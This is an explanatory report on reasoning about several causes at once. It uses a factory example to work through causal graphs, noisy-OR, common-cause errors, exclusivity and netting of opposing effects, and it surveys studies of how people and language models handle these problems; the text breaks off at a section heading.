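# Multi-factor causal and logical reasoning in language models, and pipelines that pass causal graphs to a symbolic engine

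## What does correct reasoning about several causes involve?

Multi-factor causal reasoning means drawing conclusions about an outcome that depends on more than one cause. A doctor does this when either of two diseases could explain a fever, as does a factory planner when a storm, a supplier or a worn machine could each disrupt production. The causes may exclude one another, share a cause of their own, or have opposite effects on the outcome, and each case needs a different calculation. Researchers have tested language models on such problems. Some have also built systems in which the model only turns the text into a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a separate program does the calculation.

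A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It writes an answer one short piece at a time, and this process doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer are its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write long ones. A symbolic engine is a program, such as a logic solver or a probability calculator, that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules. The same statements always yield the same answer, and a wrong statement usually yields a wrong answer. Extraction is the step in which a language model produces those statements from a text. A pipeline is the whole process from text to final answer.

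The division of labour makes sense because answering a causal question involves two different kinds of work. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) splits a correct answer into six steps: extract the causal graph, decide what type of question it is, write the question in symbols, collect the available numbers, derive an expression that those numbers can fill, and do the arithmetic. The first four steps are mostly careful reading, so someone who calculates perfectly can still fail at any of them.

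### A factory and its causal graph

The following text is short enough to hold in the head, and it contains all three complications.

> On any day there is a 20% chance of a storm. In a storm, the power fails with probability 0.6 and the road closes with probability 0.5. Without a storm, each has probability 0.05. The plant needs a part that comes from either the north supplier (60% of days) or the south supplier (40%), never from both. The north supplier is late 1 time in 10, the south supplier 3 times in 10. Overtime adds 12% to the day's running hours, and output rises in step with running hours. But overtime also raises the chance of a breakdown from 5% to 16%, and a breakdown means losing the whole day's output.

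Drawing the graph starts with picking the variables, the things that can take different values. The nine variables here are storm, power cut, road closure, supplier, late part, overtime, running hours, breakdown and output. There are seven arrows between them. The storm has arrows to the power cut and the road closure, and the supplier has one to the late part. Overtime has arrows to running hours and breakdown, each of which has an arrow to output.

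In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from Y to Z means that Y makes some difference to Z through a process that no other variable in the model mediates. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the model includes. If the factory graph also included "fallen power line", the storm might no longer be a direct cause of the power cut.

The graph has three separate pieces. It has no arrow from the power cut to output because the text doesn't link them, though anyone who knows factories would expect one, since machines need electricity. Whether the graph is right depends on whether the question is about the text or a real plant, and the two are easy to confuse.

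The suppliers "north" and "south" are mutually exclusive on any given day, so the simplest treatment is a single variable, supplier, with two possible values, rather than two yes-or-no variables. The graph then cannot represent "both", and the probabilities of the two values add up to 1.

Modellers sometimes have good reasons to want separate variables anyway. *How to model mutually exclusive events based on independent causal pathways* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an autopsy, where a death is natural, a suicide, an accident or a murder, and each possibility has its own background factors. If one variable holds all the possibilities, its probability table needs an entry for every combination of background factors, relevant or not, which comes to 768 entries in one of the paper's examples. Fenton and colleagues show that splitting the variable and adding a constraint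 that exactly one of the events is true distorts the probabilities. With two events at 0.7 and 0.3, the constraint moves the first to about 0.84, even though there is no new evidence. It would also move the factory's north supplier from 0.6 to 0.69. Their solution adds another variable, with probabilities chosen to preserve the original figures.

### Dependence and independence

Most of the numbers in the factory text are conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

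P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

So 0.6 is the probability of a power cut given a storm. The probability of a storm given a power cut is a different quantity, which also depends on how common storms are and how often the power fails in good weather. Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives the probability of both only if they are independent.

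Whether two events are independent can depend on what one already knows. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A. The storm is a *common cause* of the power cut and the road closure, which makes them dependent, so a manager who finds the lights out has some reason to expect a closed road. If the manager then looks out of the window and sees the storm, the chance of a closed road is 0.5 whether or not the lights are out. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this by saying that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

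That last step is an assumption built into the graph, and it can be false. One failure listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy occurs when the modeller measures a common cause too coarsely. If violent storms usually bring down the lines and flood the road, while mild storms do neither, then a yes-or-no variable for storms does not distinguish the two. Even to someone who knew there was a storm, a power cut would be evidence that it was violent, and so that the road was closed. In the factory text, the storm is only present or absent, and the graph above assumes that this is enough detail.

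If the assumption holds, it saves a great deal of work. The probability of any full combination of values is the product, over all variables, of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the storm piece:

P(storm, power, road) = P(storm) × P(power | storm) × P(road | storm)

Three yes-or-no variables would ordinarily take seven numbers to describe completely. This product takes five, and the text contains exactly those five.

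In a *chain*, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, overtime affects running hours, which affect output. In a simple chain, once you know the middle variable, the first gives no further information about the last. But overtime also affects output through breakdowns, so you would need to know both the running hours and whether the machine broke down before overtime gave no further information about output.

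A *collider* is a variable that is the effect of two or more causes, and it behaves in the opposite way from a common cause. Two unrelated causes are independent at first but become dependent once somebody observes their shared effect. The psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann tested this on 48 people, and *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reused the task to compare people with language models. One version asks the reader to assume that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. If a society has high mobility, learning that it is highly urbanized should make low interest in religion *less* likely, because urbanization already explains the mobility. This inference is called "explaining away", and people made it only weakly. When they had no information about the effect, they also judged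 one cause more likely if the other was present, although nothing in the set-up linked the two.

Output is the collider in the factory graph, but running hours and breakdowns, which both affect it, depend on each other through overtime even without conditioning on output.

Dependence data alone often cannot determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. If X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, the data fit a chain from X through Y to Z, a chain from Z through Y to X, and a common cause Y equally well. Only a collider, where X and Z both cause Y, produces a different pattern. Choosing among the other three requires more information, such as the order of events, an experiment, or a verb like "causes" in a text.

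### Observing and intervening

Observing an event is different from causing it. When the manager observes a power cut, it is evidence about the weather and therefore about the road. When an electrician turns off the main switch, the power also goes out, but the weather and the road don't change.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and removes every arrow in the graph that points into that variable, leaving the other arrows in place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, writes P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y after an intervention on X, to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X).

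A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same causal structure as the storm. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. An onlooker who sees her eat a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65, against 0.12 if she eats none. Giving up bananas would not reduce her migraines, however. If she chooses whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, this removes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way.

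The overtime sentence in the factory text depends on this distinction. The text contains no probability of overtime because the plant chooses whether to run it. The word "raises" indicates that choosing overtime changes the probability of a breakdown from 5% to 16%. If we knew only that breakdowns occur on 16% of overtime days and 5% of other days, we could not use the figures in the same way. Managers might order overtime in busy weeks, when the machines are already worn, and the busy week would then be a common cause of overtime and breakdowns. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the same point with a job-training scheme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not.

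Counterfactual questions require more, because they are about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which you are offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, you call heads, and you lose. As policies, calling heads and calling tails have the same expected value, but in this instance calling tails would have won you $10,000.

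Ordinary probabilities are often not enough to fully answer such questions. Suppose 11% of people exposed to asbestos get lung cancer and 6% of the unexposed do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance that an exposed patient would have escaped the disease without the exposure at between 0.45 and 1, and those two percentages alone cannot narrow the range. Similarly, the factory text supports a forecast for tomorrow's overtime shift but does not settle whether yesterday's breakdown would have happened anyway.

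### Combining several causes of one effect

The arrows into a variable show what affects it, but not how the influences combine. The most common rule for yes-or-no variables is the noisy-OR, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1961, according to *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (Heckerman, 2013). Under this rule, each cause that is present has its own separate chance of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if none of them produces it.

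Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper that goes back to 1987, sets out two conditions. Each cause must be able to produce the effect alone, with some probability p. And that probability must not depend on which other causes are present. Then, for the causes that are present:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With ten yes-or-no causes, a full table has 1,024 rows to fill in, while the noisy-OR needs only ten numbers.

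Most effects can also occur when none of the listed causes is present. The usual way to represent this is a "leak", an extra cause that is always on and stands for everything the model omits. In the factory text, the leak for power cuts is the 0.05 that applies without a storm. The 0.6 for a stormy day already includes this leak, so combining it with 0.05 would count the leak twice. The power stays on in a storm only if neither the storm nor anything else cuts it, so 0.4 = 0.95 × (1 − p), where p, the storm's own strength as a cause, is about 0.58.

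Henrion tried the rule on a model of root disease in apple trees, built with a plant pathologist. Late-season growth, which makes a tree more vulnerable to cold, has three possible causes, including late pruning and a warm autumn. The pathologist put the chance of late growth at 0.1 with no cause present, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone, 0.8 after late pruning alone, and 0.9 after both. With the leak handled correctly, the noisy-OR gives 0.91 for both together, calculated from the first three figures.

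The same figures can be used to calculate how strong explaining away should be. Suppose, for illustration, that warm autumns and late pruning each occur in half of all years, independently, and that the third cause is absent. A grower who sees late growth should put the chance of a warm autumn at 0.63. The grower should lower that to 0.53 on learning that somebody pruned late, or raise it to 0.86 on learning that nobody did.

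Whether the two conditions hold depends on the subject matter. They suit diseases and symptoms reasonably well, and *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) defends the rule there by arguing that a disease is, typically by definition, enough to cause its symptoms. They fail if one cause weakens or strengthens another. Choosing the size of the leak also takes judgement. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) compares more than 20 language models against a noisy-OR with a leak, and notes that a small leak is not always correct because some tasks legitimately allow for unmentioned causes.

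The noisy-OR rule assumes that causes act independently, but they need not occur independently. Two causes that both result from a storm can still act separately on a third thing. The rule is then right for each combination of causes, but one must still work out from the graph how often each combination occurs. The rule doesn't help with the two suppliers, because they are never both present on the same day.

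It also cannot handle overtime, since in a noisy-OR an added cause can only make the effect more likely. For causes that push a quantity up or down, Heckerman describes a "noisy adder", in which each cause contributes a positive or negative amount and the effect is the total. It came out of work on blood disorders, where diseases and drugs both change a patient's white-blood-cell count. Even this does not fit the factory, because a breakdown does not subtract a fixed amount from output. It wipes out whatever the day would have produced, extra hours included:

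output = running hours × (0 after a breakdown, 1 otherwise)

Netting, or combining opposing effects into one overall effect, therefore takes more than adding a gain to a loss. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) note in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that economists commonly treat a total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but that this holds only in linear models. Two opposing effects can cancel exactly, but only if their sizes happen to match, and a text that merely mentions one effect in each direction gives no reason to think they do.

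## What are the three typical errors?

In problems with several causes, a planner can copy every number correctly from the factory text and still combine them by the wrong rule. Three such errors are typical. The first is treating mutually exclusive conditions as if both held, for instance by counting the risk of a late part from both the north and the south supplier on the same day. The second is multiplying the probabilities of two events as though they were independent, when a common cause such as the storm links them. The third is netting two opposing effects, such as the extra hours and extra breakdowns from overtime, without the information needed to do so. These wrong answers tend to look reasonable because they usually come from a formula that is right for some other problem.

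### Counting both suppliers

How often is the part late? Over 100 typical days, the north supplier delivers on 60 and is late on 6 of them, and the south supplier delivers on 40 and is late on 12. That makes 18 late days:

P(late) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18

This is the law of total probability. To find the probability of an outcome, we divide the possibilities into cases that don't overlap and that leave nothing out, multiply the probability of each case by the probability of the outcome in that case, and add the products.

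The error is to treat 0.1 and 0.3 as two hazards that the plant faces every day. The chance of avoiding both would then be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance of a late part 0.37, about twice the true figure. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give this formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. It is also the noisy-OR with both causes present. It would be the right calculation if the plant ordered a part from each supplier every day and the question were how often at least one came late.

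0.37 must be wrong, because the true figure is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.3 and so has to lie between them. The calculation also never uses the 60% and the 40%, which are half the numbers in that part of the text.

A subtler version of this error does use them. The chance that the north supplier delivers and is late is 0.06, and for the south supplier it is 0.12. Someone may still combine the two as independent events, which gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.88 = 0.173. This is close enough to the correct answer, 0.18, to be mistaken for a rounding difference. The two events cannot occur on the same day, so their probabilities should be added, which gives 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18.

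It is easy to confuse "exclusive" with "independent", perhaps because both words suggest that two things are separate. Ferson and colleagues class exclusivity as an extreme form of dependence, since one event rules out the other. They also point out that exclusivity limits how probable the events can be. Two events that each happen more than half the time must sometimes overlap, so if they are labeled exclusive, either the text is wrong or the reader has misread it.

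The error also affects reasoning from effects back to causes. If the part is late, the chance that it came from the south is 0.12 / 0.18, or two thirds, and the chance that it came from the north is one third. With two daily hazards, the figures are 0.3 / 0.37 = 0.81 for the south and 0.1 / 0.37 = 0.27 for the north. These add up to more than 1, which is impossible for mutually exclusive explanations.

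### Multiplying across a common cause

The power fails on 16% of all days (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05), and the road closes on 14% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05). Multiplying these rates to estimate how often both happen on the same day gives 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.0224, or about eight days a year.

That would be right only for independent events, and the storm links these two. The chance of a closed road is 0.39 on a day with a power cut, against 0.14 over all days. The correct calculation goes through the weather:

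P(power cut and road closure) = 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.5) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.062

That is about 23 days a year, nearly three times the first answer. The correct calculation also uses multiplication, but separately for stormy and calm days.

The direction of the error depends on the question. The chance of *at least one* of the two events is 0.16 + 0.14 − 0.062 = 0.238, but assuming independence gives 0.278, which is too high. When bad events tend to occur together, fewer days have any bad event than if the events were independent, but more of those days have both.

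Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. A safety system with two pumps looks very reliable if you multiply their failure rates, but a single fire or flood can disable both. Ferson and colleagues note that in engineering practice such failures can often outweigh random hardware faults.

### What can be said when the dependence is unknown

Suppose the text gave only the 16% and the 14% and never mentioned storms. Multiplying would have no support, but the answer would still not be arbitrary. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all, which caps the probability at 0.14. For the lower limit, start from

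P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

No probability exceeds 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and it is never below zero. The same kind of argument limits the probability of at least one event. Together:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

These are the Fréchet inequalities. George Boole knew at least the first of them in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without information about how the events depend on each other. The probability reaches the upper limit of 0.14 if the road closes only on days when the power fails, and the lower limit of 0 if the two never coincide.

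Often a reader knows a little more, such as that bad weather tends to cause both events. Positive dependence means that the events happen together at least as often as they would if they were independent, so the product of their probabilities becomes the lower limit for both happening. For the factory, the limits narrow as follows.

| What the reader knows | Power cut and road closure | At least one of them |
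|---|---|---|
| Only the two separate probabilities | 0 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Also that the dependence is positive | 0.0224 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.278 |
| The storm figures in the factory text | 0.062 | 0.238 |

If two events have any positive link, multiplying their probabilities gives the lowest joint probability the evidence allows, whereas a cautious risk assessor would want the highest. Independence is therefore not a neutral assumption, though people often treat it as one when they know nothing about the link.

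The error from ignoring dependence varies with the question and with how rare the events are. Ferson and colleagues give an example of two events with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005. If the events can only be negatively dependent, the chance of at least one is between 0.007985 and 0.008, so ignoring the dependence causes almost no error. If they can only be positively dependent, the chance of both is between 0.000015 and 0.003, a 200-fold range. A reasoner can therefore ignore dependence on many "or" questions about rare events without anyone noticing, but be wrong by a large factor on an "and" question.

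### Netting the overtime effects

Overtime adds 12% to running hours and raises the chance of a breakdown from 5% to 16%. A hurried reader might subtract the 11-point drop in uptime (the share of days without a breakdown) from the 12% gain in hours and wrongly conclude that the plant comes out about 1% ahead.

Let 100 units be the output of an ordinary day without a breakdown. Expected output is then:

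without overtime: 100 × 0.95 = 95

with overtime: 112 × 0.84 = 94.08

So overtime loses the plant about 1%. Subtracting 11 from 12 fails for two reasons. One is that the figures have different units. Twelve is a percentage of hours, while 11 is a number of percentage points, and a fall from 95% to 84% is a relative fall of 11.6%. The Global Investigative Journalism Network covers the difference in its guide *4 Tips for Avoiding Math Errors When Reporting* because reporters often confuse the two measures.

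Correcting the units still leaves an apparent gain of 12% − 11.6% = 0.4%. The remaining error is adding effects that multiply. A breakdown on an overtime day also removes the extra hours, which subtracts another 1.4%, more than the apparent gain.

### Why a plus and a minus leave the sign open

What if a text gives no numbers and says only that overtime lengthens the running day and causes more breakdowns? The computer scientist Michael Wellman dealt with this kind of question in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). Such a network is a causal graph whose arrows carry signs instead of probabilities. An arrow from A to B gets a plus if, whatever values B's other direct causes take, B is at least as probable with A as without it:

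P(B | A, x) ≥ P(B | not A, x) for every combination x of the other causes

For a quantity such as output, a plus means that more of the cause makes high values more likely, and a minus means that it makes them less likely. A zero means no influence, and a question mark means that the direction is unknown or varies with the other causes.

*Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, posted online in 2013 but much older) gives the rules for combining signs along a chain and across parallel paths.

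| Signs | One after the other in a chain | On parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | ? |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| + and ? | ? | ? |
| 0 and ? | 0 | ? |

In the factory, the path from overtime through running hours to output has two positive links, so it is positive. The path through breakdowns has one positive and one negative link, so it is negative. These parallel paths have opposite signs, so the overall sign is ambiguous ("?").

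In a chain of yes-or-no variables from A to B to C, the effect of A on C is the change A makes in the probability of B multiplied by the change B makes in the probability of C, so its sign depends only on the signs of those two changes. Effects along parallel paths are added, so when one is positive and the other negative, the sign of the total depends on which is larger in magnitude.

In the factory example, if overtime raised the breakdown risk to only 10%, with every arrow and sign unchanged, expected output would be 112 × 0.9 = 100.8, and overtime would be worthwhile. At the 16% in the text it is not worthwhile, and at about 15.2% it makes no difference. A rule that used only the signs would give the same answer in all three cases, so it would be wrong in at least two.

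A plus and a minus combine to a question mark, not a zero, and the question mark spreads through the graph. If output affects the plant's revenue, the effect of overtime on revenue is also unknown. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013; originally from 1998) illustrates this with flu shots. A shot lowers the chance of flu but raises the chance of a sore arm, and flu and a sore arm both reduce well-being. Signs alone cannot determine the shot's net effect on well-being, or any further decision that depends on it.

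The sign can sometimes be determined without a complete set of numbers. Liu and Wellman calculate numerically for one variable at a time and stop as soon as the sign is clear. On random networks of ten variables, this took 70% to 86% of the steps of a full calculation, averaged over 10,000 networks in each setting.

In *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, first published in 1999, Renooij and van der Gaag (2013) classify each influence as strong or weak relative to a cut-off instead of using exact probabilities. In their made-up medical example, antibiotics reduce diarrhoea by curing typhoid but can also cause it by disturbing the gut bacteria. With a cut-off of 0.3, both links on the typhoid path are strong and both links on the bacteria path are weak. The typhoid path therefore lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the bacteria path raises it by at most 0.09,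 so on balance the antibiotics cannot make diarrhoea more likely. If each path had one strong and one weak link, these labels would not determine the net effect.

### When netting is valid

The direction of a combined effect is clear without numbers when the individual effects point the same way, since two positive effects add up to a positive one. If the effects oppose each other, working out the net direction requires their sizes in the same unit, normally that of the outcome.

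They also need a rule for combining the effects. If the effects are additive, as in a noisy adder, the total is their sum. If they are proportional, as with hours and uptime, one can convert each to a factor and multiply: 1.12 × (0.84 / 0.95) = 0.990, the same loss of about 1%.

Addition also works, approximately, for small changes. Wellman (2013), in *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, another old paper with a recent posting date, gets this from the chain rule of calculus. The total rate of change is the direct rate plus the product of the rates along the indirect path. To see how far this stretches, suppose the plant could run any fraction t of the overtime shift, with the extra hours and the extra breakdown risk both in proportion to t. Expected output would be:

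(100 + 12t) × (0.95 − 0.11t) = 95 + 0.4t − 1.32t²

The 0.4t term is the net effect of a gain of 11.4 units from hours and a loss of 11 from breakdowns. For a very short shift, it is nearly the whole effect, and overtime helps slightly. The last term is the loss of extra hours to breakdowns, which grows with the square of t and cancels the gain once the shift reaches about 30% of full length. Netting therefore gives the right sign for a little overtime but the wrong sign for the full shift.

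Even a correct net effect describes only the average. About five in six overtime days produce 112 units and the rest produce none, so no single day produces the expected 94.08. A manager who has promised a customer 110 units tomorrow needs overtime, even though it lowers expected output.

### People make related errors

People make these errors too. Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, ran three studies of how consumers combine percentage changes, the last in a real shop, and found that people tend to treat the percentages as whole numbers and add them. In their example, as retold by the Mathematical Association of America (2007), a shop takes 25% off a price and then another 25% off the reduced price. Most consumers think they are saving 50%, but they are saving just under 44% because the second discount applies to a smaller amount.

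People can also ignore a common cause, an error called correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated hints. In one round the four independent hints were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw these hints. Others saw the 12, followed by its average with each of the other hints, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original hints from these numbers, but simply averaging the four numbers counts the 12 several times and gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Answers differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds.

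Most participants either corrected fully for the overlap or ignored it altogether. Tripling the payment did not help, but simplifying the problem did. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means complete neglect, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for the overlapping messages and 0.00 when there were only two hints and one overlapping message. Most people answered correctly once they had worked with both kinds of message and could see the difference, so the main obstacle was failing to notice the dependence, not arithmetic.

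At the 1999 trial of Sally Clark in England, a paediatrician put the chance of two sudden unexplained infant deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million by squaring the chance of one, about 1 in 8,500. This calculation assumed the deaths were independent, but they need not be, since two children in one family share genes and a home. The court convicted her of murdering both babies, and the conviction was overturned only in 2003, as Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts.

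Forecasters can make the same mistake when they break an event into stages. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that, once Trump had passed four stages, these figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets had it at 74%. Multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance of passing a stage *given* that the candidate has passed all the earlier ones. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's diagnosis that forecasters tend to skip this condition and picture the candidate as they see him today, not as he would look after four victories. If each of six stages has a 50% chance when considered on its own, the chance of passing all six can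 be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage reproduced by the blog Farnam Street, cites a 1972 study by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran as evidence that people *overestimate* the chance that several events will all happen. They start from the probability of a single event and do not lower it enough. This is compatible with the previous finding, because the rounds of a gamble are independent, so multiplying their probabilities is correct and people do too little of it, whereas the stages of a political campaign depend on one another.

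## How often do language models make these errors?

The error rate depends on the model, the type of error, and how much of the problem the prompt spells out. Two of the strongest models of late 2026 handle dependent evidence almost perfectly when the prompt gives every number, while smaller models from the same companies get the same questions badly wrong. Researchers have tested reasoning about dependence most thoroughly. The evidence on exclusive conditions is less direct, and that on netting is weaker still.

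### Exclusive outcomes

Counting both of the factory's suppliers on the same day made the probabilities of where a late part came from add up to more than 1. Researchers can check a model's answers for totals above 1 without knowing the true probabilities.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for this error with 160 short texts. For 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence makes another definitely true, definitely false, or neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with passages that pointed to yes, no, or no clear answer. Each text therefore had three possible labels, and every prompt stated that exactly one applies. The researchers asked separately for the probability of each label, of its negation, and of "either" of the other two.

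In September 2026 they ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so it may not be a language model in the ordinary sense. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's summed to 0.71 on average and to less than 1 for 132 of the texts.

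Only Jev's error resembles counting both suppliers. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the single-label probabilities have to average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.38. Its answers to the "either … or" questions were about 0.04 too low. They should have equaled the sum of Jev's probabilities for the two labels, but they fell 0.137 short. About two thirds of that gap came from rating the single labels too high.

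Jev can also choose among all three labels in one question, which forces its probabilities to sum to 1. This is the same remedy as giving the factory graph one supplier variable with two values. The probability Jev gave the same label differed by 0.09 on average between this format and separate questions, and rescaling the separate answers to sum to 1 did not reduce the difference.

Qwen's shortfall depends partly on how its probabilities are measured. Li and colleagues first used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. By this measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write its probabilities as numbers, it rejected both in only 10 pairs, but now accepted both in 47. Its written single-label probabilities averaged about 0.34, so three of them summed to roughly 1.03. Much of the apparent error therefore came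 from the method of measurement, although the written answers were still inconsistent on many individual texts.

Similar checks work on forecasts before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 for an event and 0.6 for the event not happening. A trader could replace these prices with the consistent pair 0.555 and 0.445 and, under a logarithmic scoring rule, gain 0.095 whatever happened. If the forecasts were 0.7 and 0.3, the guaranteed profit would be zero. Li and colleagues cite an outside audit that used a related measure of guaranteed loss on 4,749 families of questions. Jev's loss was 0.081, compared with 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models not tuned for the task.

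*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events. P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B), but GPT-4's answers systematically broke this rule, in a pattern much like people's. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tests another rule, that a narrow claim cannot be more probable than a broader claim that contains it. In the 2026 test, Jev broke this second rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks and Qwen in 14.5%.

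Stronger models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to 1 almost perfectly. But that result covers only two outcomes, and in Li and colleagues' own data Jev was far closer to coherent on two outcomes than on three.

These tests measure whether a model's stated probabilities about ambiguous texts respect exclusivity, but not how often a model breaks exclusivity in a calculation. In the supplier problem, the text gives every number and the difficulty is in choosing the rule. A model could pass all the tests and still combine 0.1 and 0.3 as though both suppliers delivered on the same day.

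### Independent causes and explaining away

A reasoner can make two mistakes about a collider, and people tend to make both. The first is to explain away too little once the effect is known. The other is to treat one cause as evidence about the other before the effect is known. This second mistake is called a *Markov violation*, after the Markov condition, the assumption that lets one read independence off a causal graph.

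Dettki and colleagues (2025) gave eleven such questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro, all models from 2024 or earlier. Each prompt described the causes and the effect, stated what the reader had observed, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro strayed further from treating the causes as independent than the 48 human participants did. They also got explaining away backwards. In a society with high mobility, they rated one cause as *more* likely after learning that the other was present. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the people. Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating the causes as independent.

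So even among older models, the error was common in some and largely absent from others. In *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) put the same eleven questions to more than 20 models. They varied the prompts in three ways, for eight conditions. Each prompt either kept the original story or replaced the variable names with random strings, so that the model could not draw on prior knowledge. It came with or without irrelevant sentences, and it asked either for the number alone or for step-by-step reasoning first.

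Their two measures are simple differences between a reasoner's own answers, with C₁ and C₂ for the causes and E for the effect:

explaining away = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

Markov violation = the size of the gap between P(C₁ | C₂) and P(C₁ | not C₂)

A sound reasoner has an explaining-away score above zero and a Markov violation score of exactly zero. The apple growers' figures from earlier in this report give an explaining-away score of 0.86 − 0.53 = 0.33. The people in the experiment scored about 0.1, and most models scored well above that. Most models also had Markov violations close to zero, while people's were clearly larger. A minority of models treated the two causes as linked, as people did. According to Dettki, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 treated them as independent.

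On this task, most language models follow the rules of the causal graph more closely than university students do, which is evidence against the general claim that language models cannot handle independent causes.

But a high explaining-away score is not necessarily correct. The stories give no base rates or causal strengths, so no answer is exactly right. Suppose a reasoner assumes that each cause always produces the effect and that nothing else can. If the effect is present and one cause is absent, the other cause must be present. If the first cause is present, it fully explains the effect, and the probability of the other returns to its original value, say 0.5. The score is then 0.5, which is very high, and it comes entirely from an assumption that the story did not state.

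Many models tend to rely only on the causes stated in the text. The researchers fitted a noisy-OR with a leak to each model's answers and subtracted the leak from the average strength of the causes. The result is near 1 for a reasoner who relies entirely on the stated causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1, and most models scored above people, who seem to allow for unmentioned causes. This tendency is an advantage when a text is complete. It would be a weakness with a plant manager's hasty notes, which may leave out causes, such as whatever makes the lights go out on a calm day.

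Irrelevant text in the prompt also made the models reason worse. It weakened explaining away in many of them and made Markov violations more frequent, though still less frequent than in people. Step-by-step reasoning mostly restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied widely when it had to answer at once and much less when it could reason first. Dettki and colleagues had no human answers for the prompts with irrelevant text or random names, so they compared the models' answers to those prompts with human answers to the original stories.

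### Evidence that shares a source

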